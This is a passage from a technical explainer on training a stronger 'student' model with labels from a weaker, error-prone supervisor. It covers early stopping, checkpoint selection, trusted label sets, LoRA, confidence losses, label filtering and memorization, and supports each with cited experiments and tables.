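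The supervisor is a linear network and can't use the hard signals, because a weight that responds positively to a pattern responds negatively to its reverse. It therefore gets about half of the inputs with only hard signals wrong, for an overall accuracy of about 85%. The student has an extra layer with ReLU units, so different units can detect a pattern and its reverse. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal, which the supervisor labels correctly by using the easy one.

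Oh and colleagues prove separate results for scarce and abundant data. When data are scarce, each input's own noise gives the student a convenient way to fit its label. The student reaches near-zero training loss, which means that it has fitted the wrong labels too. Its accuracy on new inputs then depends on the quantity

n·b²·s⁴ / (σ⁴·d)

where n is the number of training examples, b the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, s the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions in each patch. Above some constant, the student's error on new inputs is close to zero even though it has memorized every mistake, an outcome known as benign overfitting. Below another constant, its error is at least 12% of the share of inputs with only hard signals. Early stopping is unnecessary in the first case. In the second, the student mainly needs more data.

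When data are abundant, the student learns the signals faster than it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point the student gives the true label for every training input, including the mislabeled ones, and is almost always right on new inputs. The theorem doesn't cover later training, but their experiments do, using a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate.

| Training examples | Value of the quantity above | Result |
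|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fits every label, accuracy on new inputs stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 14 | Ends above the supervisor's accuracy |
| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect on new inputs at first, then gets worse as it fits the wrong labels |

As in the invoice calculation earlier, the mislabeled inputs affect training most once the student has learned the signals. With 20,000 examples, the student can't easily fit the wrong labels using the noise alone, so it starts to unlearn the hard signals. The supervisor's guesses are also a fixed function of the input, and the student may have enough examples to begin learning that function. In further runs in this setting, the student's accuracy often leveled off near or below the supervisor's.

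Early stopping can therefore become more important as the supervisor labels more data, contrary to what a developer used to ordinary overfitting would expect. Oh and colleagues also tested this on altered images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9, surrounded each digit with noise, and joined two digits that were both odd or both even. Each student learned to tell odd pairs from even ones, training for 300 epochs without early stopping.

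| Training examples | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence. Each amount of data had five runs, and the standard deviation of the students' accuracy between runs (1.2 to 4.0 points) was larger than most of these gains.

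### How much stopping helped language models

In Burns and colleagues' experiments on preference data, accuracy fell before the end of the first epoch when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When the student was only somewhat larger, accuracy usually rose throughout the epoch. A much stronger student has more accuracy to lose because it can initially correct more of its supervisor's mistakes.

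To see how much a perfect stopping rule could help, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on true labels, which a developer with only a faulty supervisor wouldn't have.

| Task | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | The final model | About 15 points |
| Language datasets | Stopping on the supervisor's labels | About 10 points |
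| Preference data | The final model | About 5 points |

Using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training captured only about a third of the possible gain on the language datasets. The shortfall was larger, about 15 points, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. A loss function that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers reduced that shortfall to about 5 points.

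These figures may be slightly too high because Burns and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the same noisy measurements they report, and some of the chosen checkpoints scored well partly by chance. The gains in accuracy are also modest. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 90%, 10 points of PGR amount to 2 points of accuracy. On the preference data, where PGR was usually about 10%, even perfect stopping would have left most of the gap.

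Since accuracy can peak partway through the first epoch, a developer who saves one checkpoint per epoch may miss the best student. Spacing checkpoints by ratios may work better than spacing them evenly, because under the formula 1 − exp(−λt), the time needed to fit a direction is proportional to 1/λ. As much may therefore change between 1% and 2% of an epoch as between 50% and 100%. Saving at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% covers this range with seven checkpoints.

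### Why the supervisor's labels select the wrong checkpoint

The usual way to choose a checkpoint is to pick the one that scores highest on held-out data. If the supervisor labeled those data, this selects for agreement with the supervisor. Suppose the task has two possible answers, the supervisor is 80% accurate, and the developer has two checkpoints:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
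| Right on items the supervisor labels correctly | 95% | 98% |
| Right on items the supervisor labels wrongly | 60% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 83.4% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 84% | 93.4% |

B scores more than 9 points higher on agreement, but A is 4.6 points more accurate. If the strong ceiling is 90%, choosing B over A lowers PGR from 0.80 to 0.34.

Write a for the student's accuracy on the items that the supervisor labels correctly, w for its accuracy on the others, and s for the supervisor's accuracy. Then

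accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·w

agreement = s·a + (1 − s)·(1 − w)

Accuracy and agreement both rise when the student learns more of what the supervisor gets right. When the student starts to repeat the supervisor's mistakes, w falls, which lowers accuracy and raises agreement. From A to B, the rise in a adds 2.4 points to both scores, while the fall in w takes 7 points from accuracy and adds 7 to agreement.

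This problem arises only if the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes on inputs that it hasn't trained on. If the mistakes are random, the student can't match them on held-out items except by chance. With two answers and an error rate of e, agreement is then

agreement = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy

As long as e is below one half, the checkpoint with the highest agreement is also the most accurate, apart from sampling error. Sampling error matters more as the error rate rises. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, a 2-point difference in accuracy becomes a 1.6-point difference in agreement when 20% of labels are wrong, but only a 0.2-point difference when 80% are wrong.

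The developer should find out whether the supervisor's mistakes are predictable before using its labels to choose a checkpoint. If they are, a larger held-out set labeled by the supervisor doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the supervisor, not of how often the model is correct.

### How large a trusted set must be

A trusted set avoids this problem because its labels are correct, but experts must check them, so it is usually small. The size it needs depends on how similar the checkpoints are. On a task with two answers, items on which two checkpoints give the same answer say nothing about which is better, since both are right or both are wrong. If the checkpoints answer a share D of items differently and their accuracies differ by g, the number of items needed for a 95% chance of picking the better one is roughly

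n = 2.7 × (D − g²) / g²

| Difference in accuracy | Items answered differently | Trusted items needed | Items on which the checkpoints differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 points | 12% | 150 | 18 |
| 2 points | 8% | 540 | 43 |
| 1 point | 6% | 1,600 | 97 |

Experts need to label only the inputs on which the two checkpoints disagree, as when comparing a student with its supervisor. The developer can find these by running both checkpoints on a large random sample of unlabeled inputs. The experts shouldn't see which checkpoint gave which answer. To choose between checkpoints one point apart in accuracy, they would need to label about 100 items instead of 1,600. These labels show only which checkpoint is better, so the developer still needs an ordinary trusted set to estimate the chosen checkpoint's accuracy.

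That estimate should again come from items that were not used to choose the checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints are all 80% accurate and the developer scores them on 200 items, the standard error of each score is 2.8 points. If the scores were independent, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes, so the real bias is smaller.

A trusted set can also fail if the experts who label it share the supervisor's blind spot. They will mark the supervisor's mistakes as correct, so the student will score higher by imitating those mistakes, just as it does on the supervisor's labels. The set may also contain too few rare inputs. If one vendor accounts for 5% of invoices, a random set of 200 contains about 10 from that vendor, too few to show that the student has started to imitate the supervisor's mistakes on them. The developer can add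 items from such groups and score them separately. If the best checkpoint for one group is a poor one for another, the developer has to decide which mistakes matter more.

Holding data out also leaves less for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.4% when the held-out share rose from 5% to 30%. This matters little when a model supplies the labels, because the developer can usually label more inputs to replace the ones held out.

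### Rules that need no held-out labels

Yuan and colleagues propose a rule, called Label Wave, for developers who have no held-out data. After each epoch, the developer counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, averages this count over the last few epochs, and stops when the average reaches its first minimum. In practice, the developer trains for a few more epochs to confirm that the average is rising, then goes back to the checkpoint at the minimum.

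The count falls at first because the student's predictions settle as it learns the task. It rises when the student starts to fit wrong labels, which disturbs its predictions on other examples, including many correctly labeled ones. In one run, predictions became unstable on more than half of the correctly labeled examples after this point. The count falls again much later, when the student has memorized most of the individual labels, so the rule uses the first minimum.

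In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of labels wrong, the chosen checkpoint scored within one percentage point of the best in the run, both for random errors and for artificial errors that depended on the image. On the photographs relabeled by paid workers, the difference was half a point or less.

These results show that the rule can find a nearly optimal checkpoint, but even the best checkpoint may reproduce many of the supervisor's mistakes. With about 40% of labels wrong, the best checkpoint reached about 80% when the errors were random and 76% when people had made them.

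Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on their small digit classifier. One was their own, which stops at the peak of the signal they compute from the student's output probabilities, described in the previous section. For a single prediction, this signal is

complexity = S × D

where S is the entropy of the student's probabilities and D is their squared distance from a uniform distribution, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. They average it over the training set and go back to the epoch where the average is highest.

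The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch. All the wrong labels were random. "Loss plateau" means stopping when the training loss has fallen by less than 1% in five epochs. The Label Wave figures are for a version without averaging.

| Stopping rule | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
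| Final epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Loss plateau | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Complexity peak | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Agreement on 500 held-out faulty labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Agreement on 5,000 held-out faulty labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off was almost as bad as not stopping at all, because the loss keeps falling while the student memorizes wrong labels. Stopping at the complexity peak worked as well as the established rules when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but failed badly above that. With 60% and 80% of labels wrong, the peak came at around epochs 20 and 32, when the student's average confidence had reached about 0.6, while the best epochs were the third or fourth. When every wrong label was the next class up, the peak came too early,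 and stopping there lost 4 to 5 points of accuracy on average. The peak also moved by more than 20 epochs in some conditions when Baygorrea and Gomes rescaled the student's outputs without changing any predicted class, and this sensitivity to confidence makes the rule hard to trust on a new model.

Held-out faulty labels worked well in this comparison because the errors were random. The same rule fell short by about 10 points of PGR on the language datasets of Burns and colleagues, where a weaker model made the mistakes. The calculation above predicts the larger loss with 500 labels at the highest error rate, because at that rate large differences in accuracy produce only small differences in agreement.

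Label Wave was the best of the rules that use no held-out data, but it depends on a period when predictions are visibly unsettled. Yuan and colleagues warn that there may be no such period when very few labels are wrong or when the developer uses strong regularization, although early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. Averaging the count of changed predictions over several epochs makes it steadier but can delay the stop. In Baygorrea and Gomes's test with 80% of labels wrong, averaging over three epochs raised the loss from 1.1 to 3.0 points.

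The rule could also fail when the supervisor's errors are predictable. If the student learns these errors as smoothly as it learns the task, its predictions may settle on the supervisor's answers, and the first minimum would then come after the student has learned to imitate. The tests with human errors are encouraging, but they used image classifiers trained for many epochs. The only text experiment used a small network on news articles. A language model that trains for a single epoch has no earlier epoch to compare with, so the developer would have to count changes between checkpoints on a fixed sample of inputs, which neither study tested.

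A developer with a small budget for expert labels can still use prediction changes to narrow the choice of checkpoint. The number of changes suggests when the student's predictions stopped settling, and experts can then label the disagreements among three or four checkpoints around that point. The candidates should also include the pretrained student, because on the chess puzzles, some strong students that Burns and colleagues trained with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

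## Choosing regularization, losses and label filters

Early stopping selects a checkpoint from a training run. A developer can also change the run itself by limiting how the weights can move, changing the loss's target, or removing suspicious labels. Limits on the weights affect learning from right and wrong labels alike. The other changes require some way to tell right labels from wrong ones. Most use the student's own predictions for this, so they work best when the student is already better at the task than its supervisor.

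### Limits on the weights

Besides weight decay, common limits include dropout and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to them. For a d × k weight matrix, the correction is a product BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with r = 8 trains 65,536.

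Burns and colleagues ran preliminary tests of regularization, without careful tuning, on students that learned from weaker models. Stronger weight decay and dropout didn't significantly improve the students, and neither did LoRA at any rank tested. Averaging the weights over the course of training didn't help either, nor did training a new output layer before the rest of the network, which is meant to protect the pretrained features. The researchers suggest that regularization matters more when a student can fit the supervisor's labels well, and their students imitated their supervisors poorly.

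Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, found a clear benefit. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-5, which has movie review sentences labeled with five grades of sentiment, and on BANKING77, which has bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types. They made between 10% and 60% of the training labels wrong, then recorded each model's peak test accuracy and its average test accuracy over the last few epochs.

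| Dataset and wrong labels | Full fine-tuning, peak | Full fine-tuning, last epochs | LoRA, peak | LoRA, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60% random | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| BANKING77, 60% random | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| SST-5, 40% dependent on the input | 49.0% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| SST-5, 60% dependent on the input | 44.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

On SST-5, LoRA hardly changed peak accuracy. It mainly prevented the decline afterward, so stopping training at the right time would give about the same accuracy with or without LoRA. LoRA also prevented less of the decline when the errors depended on the input. With 60% of labels wrong, its advantage in the last epochs was 10.6 points for random errors but only 0.9 points for input-dependent ones.

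Differences in training length and label errors probably explain most of the conflict between the two sets of results. LoRA slows memorization, which causes harm late in long training runs. Burns and colleagues trained their students for only a few epochs, on another model's errors, so there was less memorization to prevent. This explanation is indirect, because the models and tasks also differed, and LoRA did raise the peak on BANKING77 by 3.7 points.

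The drawback of this protection, Kim and colleagues found, was that LoRA and similar methods fitted the correct labels less well when some labels were wrong. With 40% of BANKING77 labels wrong in a class-dependent way, LoRA peaked 2.4 points below full fine-tuning.

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, attributes the protection to limited capacity. A rank-r correction has

r(d + k − r)

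degrees of freedom, and Steele argues that once there are more training examples than this, there are some labelings that it cannot fit. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the limit is 65,472. That is for a single matrix, and developers usually apply LoRA to dozens, so the limit may rarely matter for a large language model. In Steele's tests on news articles with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, corrections of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the wrong labels in 50 epochs. Those of rank 32 and 64 could come close to fitting every label, even when 40% were wrong.

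Steele also derives how the best rank depends on the number of examples n and the share of wrong labels η:

best rank ∝ (n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2a + 1))

where a describes how quickly the approximation improves as the rank rises. With a = 1, going from no wrong labels to 40% lowers the best rank by only 11%. A developer who suspects errors therefore has little reason to choose a much lower rank than usual. The derivation assumes squared error, and all of Steele's experiments used random errors.

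Weight decay and dropout reduce memorization. Becker and colleagues found that both made random labels harder to predict from a network's features. But small weights and a low-rank correction are enough for a student to learn to prefer longer replies.

### When a penalty can correct the supervisor

There is a simple setting in which the student's regularization makes up for a lack of it in the supervisor. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models that train by ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the squared error. The supervisor trains on n examples with d input values each, whose labels are the truth plus random noise of variance σ². The student then trains on the supervisor's outputs for new inputs. If the true weights have a total squared size of 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is

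λ = σ²d/n

If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, the student can't do better than the supervisor, whatever its own penalty. If the supervisor's penalty is lower, the supervisor has overfitted its data, and the student may be able to correct the overfitting. When the student has more examples than input dimensions, any small enough student penalty will do this. When it has fewer, the penalty must fall within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

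For example, suppose the true weights are 1 and 0, and the supervisor has learned 1 and 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If the two inputs vary equally and independently, a student with unlimited data and a penalty of λ divides both of the supervisor's weights by 1 + λ. The best choice is λ = 0.25, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and a squared error of 0.20. But because both weights shrink by the same factor, the sign of the output doesn't change. If that sign decides between two classes, the student gives the same answers as its supervisor and is no more accurate.

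Moniri and Hassani also analyze a student that penalizes some directions more than others, which can outperform even a supervisor with the best ordinary penalty. In the example, a penalty of 4 on the second weight and none on the first gives weights of 1 and 0.1, which reduces the squared error to 0.01 and removes most of the wrong answers. They suggest that better pretraining or a more suitable architecture could give a student this kind of advantage. Ordinary weight decay can't, because it doesn't depend on which directions matter for the task.

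### Losses that discount implausible labels

Generalized cross-entropy weakens the pull of labels that the student finds implausible, many of which are wrong once the student knows the task. For a label to which the student gives probability p,

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1, and values near 0 give almost the same loss as ordinary cross-entropy. Each label pulls p^q times as hard as it would under cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its pull, but a label at p = 0.01 keeps only 4%.

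Whether this loss helps depends on the kind of label errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1% when 40% of the labels were wrong at random, but lowered it from 80.1% to 76.7% when the same share was wrong in a way that depended on the class. Burns and colleagues found no gain from this loss when weaker models supplied the labels.

Two other ways of discouraging imitation worked no better. Adding random errors to the supervisor's labels made the student copy the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not improve its final accuracy. Rewarding the student for giving the same answer to a rephrased question brought no improvement on the datasets tested, although the expansion theorem of Lang and colleagues suggests that such consistency should help a student correct mistakes.

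### The confidence loss

The method that worked best for Burns and colleagues on language tasks adds the student's own answer to the target. For a task with two answers, let w be the supervisor's probability for "yes" and p the student's. The hardened prediction h is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, h)

where CE(p, w) is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction p measured against the target w. This equals ordinary cross-entropy against a mixed target:

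target = (1 − α)w + αh

The weight α rises steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half of the examples get h = 1, which suits datasets with balanced classes. If only 5% of invoices were fraudulent, this threshold would push the student to label at least another 45% of the invoices as fraudulent. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced data, the share of examples that get h = 1 should come from the supervisor's predictions. They consider this balancing practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

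Take a fraudulent invoice to which the supervisor gives a 0.3 probability of fraud and the student gives 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.75, the target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

The pull toward the supervisor's answer shrinks from 0.6 to 0.075, and the student can settle at the target without changing its answer.

The loss works the same way when the student is wrong. Suppose the supervisor gives another fraudulent invoice a 0.7 probability of fraud, but the student gives it 0.4. The target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so the loss pushes the student further toward the wrong answer. Once α passes 0.5, which happens about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's hardened answer. The supervisor can then change that answer only indirectly, through similar examples or a shift in the threshold.

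The confidence loss helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the student repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. On individual datasets, it sometimes gave little benefit or made results worse, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

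The confidence loss can fail when the supervisor's answers are easy to copy. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer into every prompt, the average PGR with this loss was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss relies on the student's own predictions, which don't protect against the supervisor's errors once the student has learned to copy them.

The second result comes from EleutherAI, which used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The group notes that this roughly agrees with the earlier experiments, in which the loss had little effect on models of about this size. A student much larger than its supervisor may benefit more.

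### Early-learning regularization

Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularization uses the student's past predictions instead of its current answer. For each training example, the method keeps a running average t of the student's probabilities, updated after each new prediction p:

t ← βt + (1 − β)p

where β is between 0 and 1. The loss for each example is then

cross-entropy + λ ln(1 − p·t)

where p·t multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds the results. The second term becomes more negative as p and t agree more confidently, so it rewards the student for staying close to its own earlier predictions.

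Suppose a mislabeled example has two possible answers, and both p and t give the true class a probability of 0.9. The wrong label pulls that probability down with a strength of 0.9, and the second term pushes it up with a strength of 0.4λ. At λ = 2.25 the two cancel, and the student doesn't memorize the label. A correct label would push the probability up with a strength of only 0.1, but the second term adds 0.9 at the same λ. The student therefore keeps learning from correct labels when ordinary training would have nearly stopped doing so. This is an advantage over early stopping, which loses whatever the student would have learned later.

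The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Bootstrapping is an older method that, like the confidence loss, mixes the label with the student's prediction.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Bootstrapping | Early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% random | 81.9% | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| 80% random | 53.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| 40% dependent on the class | 80.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% |

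Bootstrapping barely helped these image classifiers, although a similar mixed target helped the largest language models a great deal. One likely reason is that the classifiers had no pretrained knowledge of the task.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, using a pretrained network. The labels came from the surrounding text, and about 38% were wrong. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%, a smaller gain than with most of the artificial errors. These errors are probably more predictable than the artificial ones, since a misleading product description can affect many similar items.

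The method assumes that the student's early predictions don't yet reflect the wrong labels. If the student learns a supervisor's rule in the first few hundred steps, t will contain the supervisor's mistakes, and the second term will preserve them. The second term also preserves the student's own errors. Suppose a label is correct, but both p and t give the true class only 0.1. The label pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.9, the second term pushes it down equally hard, and the student learns nothing from that example. Training on similar examples may still change its prediction, but a rare kind of input has few similar examples.

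A developer who uses either loss should therefore check the pretrained student and an early checkpoint on a trusted set. If the student is wrong on most items where it disagrees with the supervisor, the loss will probably make the student worse.

### Selecting labels by their loss

Another approach is to remove labels that are probably wrong. Small-loss selection trains the student briefly, ranks examples by loss, and continues training on those with the lowest losses. It relies on wrong labels tending to have higher losses early in training. In a popular version called co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects examples for the other. In Kim and colleagues' test with 60% random errors, co-teaching with full fine-tuning raised BERT's peak accuracy on SST-5 from 47.9% to 50.1% and its average accuracy over the last epochs from 35.5% to 46.1%.

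Kim and colleagues' own method, CleaR, makes a softer selection. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses to estimate the probability that each label is correct. It switches on the trainable parts of each layer at random, roughly with that probability, so a doubtful example still trains a few layers. In a simplified test, this averaged 48.6% over the last epochs, compared with 44.2% for a version that used the same estimates to choose examples once and for all. With 60% input-dependent errors, adding CleaR to LoRA raised the average over the last epochs from 39.8% to 44.8%, so selection by loss can help even when errors are partly predictable.

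Loss is a poor way to find wrong labels when most labels for some kind of input are wrong. If the supervisor approves 80% of one vendor's fraudulent invoices, the student may soon give each of them a 0.8 probability of being genuine. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.22 and the correct ones a loss of 1.61. A filter that removes high-loss examples will delete the correct labels and leave only wrong ones for these invoices.

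Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, point out that small-loss selection also needs a threshold or a known error rate, and that it has trouble with examples near the boundary between classes. Their method instead keeps four running averages of the student's predictions on each example, weighted toward different periods of training. It accepts a label only if the label's loss falls steadily from the oldest average to the newest. Two versions of each image must also lead to the same predictions. This removes the need for a threshold, but if a student steadily learns a supervisor's rule, the loss on the rule's wrong labels will fall steadily too.

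Steele's filter compares two LoRA corrections, of ranks 4 and 16. If the larger one fits a label much better than the smaller one, the student has probably memorized that label. With 30% random errors in the news dataset, 91% of the labels the filter flagged were wrong, and it found 91% of all the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it found only 60% of the wrong labels.

Finding the errors did not improve the classifier. Steele's full method matched plain cross-entropy on the news articles, at 91.5%, and scored lower on movie reviews, at 86.5% compared with 88.0%. Plain training was probably already ignoring most of the random errors. The flags may be more useful for deciding which labels experts should check.

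### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

If the supervisor outputs probabilities, another option is to filter by confidence, because its confident answers are usually more accurate. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. The supervisors' probabilities were generally reliable, so the filter should have selected more accurate labels. But it also discarded at least 80% of the data, and the remaining examples were probably easier than the task as a whole.

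EleutherAI trained a simple probe to predict the supervisor's labels from the pretrained student's activations, then removed the 10% of examples where the probe and the label disagreed most. This filter performed worse than plain training.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured what confidence filtering removes. They had a weaker model answer each mathematics problem ten times with written reasoning, and defined its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. As the filter became stricter, the answers became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Students improved with moderate filtering but got worse beyond a certain point.

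Their two-stage method tries to recover the difficult problems:

1. Keep the problems on which the supervisor's answers are consistent enough, and train the student on them.
2. Have this student answer each discarded problem several times, and keep those on which it is consistent.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original student on both sets.

Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

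| Student and test | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, first stage | Accuracy, both stages | PGR, no filter | PGR, first stage | PGR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

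Most of the gain came from the first stage. On MATH, the second stage added only three or four correct answers on a 500-problem test, which could easily be chance. On GSM8K, the gap between the Llama supervisor and the strong ceiling was just 5.6 points, so each additional point of accuracy raised PGR by 0.18. The results are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several filter settings.

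A PGR above 1 means that the student did better than a copy trained on the correct solutions. At best, a filter leaves only correct labels, so the form of the solutions probably matters too. A chat model's worked answers may be easier for the student to learn from than the dataset's reference solutions. Written reasoning also mattered. When the supervisor gave only final answers to the GSM8K problems, the student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

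Consistency is also an imperfect sign of correctness. A supervisor with a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the filter will keep that label at any threshold.

### Relabeling with the student

The second stage of Shi and colleagues' method depends on filtering the student's answers as well. In one Llama run on GSM8K, the first stage alone gave 80.1%. Adding the student's consistent answers for the discarded problems raised this to 81.5%, but adding all of its answers lowered it to 78.8%. A third round for DeepSeek added less than a percentage point on either test.

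EleutherAI tested a simpler version, in which the trained student relabeled its whole training set and a fresh copy then trained on the new labels. The idea was that a student more accurate than its supervisor produces better labels, so even a copy that imitates them perfectly will do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of relabeling and retraining did not consistently improve results.

One explanation is that the first student passes on the mistakes it has learned. If the supervisor was wrong on 20% of the examples, and the student repeats half of these mistakes and makes no others, the new labels are 90% correct. But the remaining errors are all ones the student found easy to learn, and a fresh copy of the same model will probably find them easy too. EleutherAI warns that after many rounds, the student might drift toward whatever pattern is most prominent in its own features, even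 if it is unrelated to the task.

The difference between the two results suggests that relabeling works better when it is limited to selected examples. Shi and colleagues kept the supervisor's answers where the supervisor was consistent, and replaced the others only where the student was consistent. Mathematics may also suit the method unusually well, because independent attempts at a problem rarely arrive at the same wrong number.

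### Rare examples that look like mistakes

All these methods risk losing correct labels for unusual inputs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated which training images networks memorize and which test images each one affects. Some memorized images were mislabeled or had little in common with the rest, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar test images. Real data often include many rare kinds of input with only a few examples each, and a network may have to memorize those examples to recognize new inputs of the same kind. Suppressing memorization therefore does the most harm to underrepresented groups.

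Becker and colleagues tested this with their penalty on features that identify individual images. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few photographs, the penalized network could no longer recognize those classes. On random subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the subset was large. But when they added wrong labels to the training data, the penalty improved accuracy substantially. So whether suppressing memorization helps depends on how many of the hard-to-fit labels are wrong and how many are merely rare.

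Overall label accuracy can rise even when a filter removes many rare, correctly labeled examples. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 invoices, of which 1,000 have the wrong label and 300 are rare but correctly labeled. A filter removes 800 of the wrong labels and 150 of the rare invoices. The remaining labels are 97.8% correct, up from 90%, but half of the rare invoices are gone. The developer may not notice, because a random trusted set of 500 would contain only about 15 such invoices.

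Experts could instead check the 950 invoices the filter flagged. Correcting the 800 wrong labels and keeping the 150 right ones would leave all 10,000 invoices in the training set, with 98% of the labels correct. If that is too expensive, experts could check a random sample of 100 flagged invoices. About 16 would have correct labels, and the developer could see whether these have anything in common, such as an unfamiliar currency or a small vendor, and then exempt those groups from the filter.

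## Choosing the model's size and the amount of data

Before training starts, a developer chooses the student's size and the number of labels to collect. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though larger language models memorize their training text faster and so might be expected to repeat more. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if one distinguishes memorizing training examples from imitating the supervisor on new inputs.

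### How quickly larger language models memorize

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of text. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to reach 90% on this measure, even at the same learning rate. They also memorized more before their loss on held-out text began to rise. Some of this lead probably comes from better prediction rather than from storing the text, because a model that predicts English well gets many tokens right even in passages it wasn't trained on.

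Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, used a stricter test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a million short sequences for one epoch. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They left out sequences that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. The share memorized grew with the number of parameters N roughly as N^b:

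| Fine-tuning data | b | 95% interval for b | Effect of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times as much memorized |
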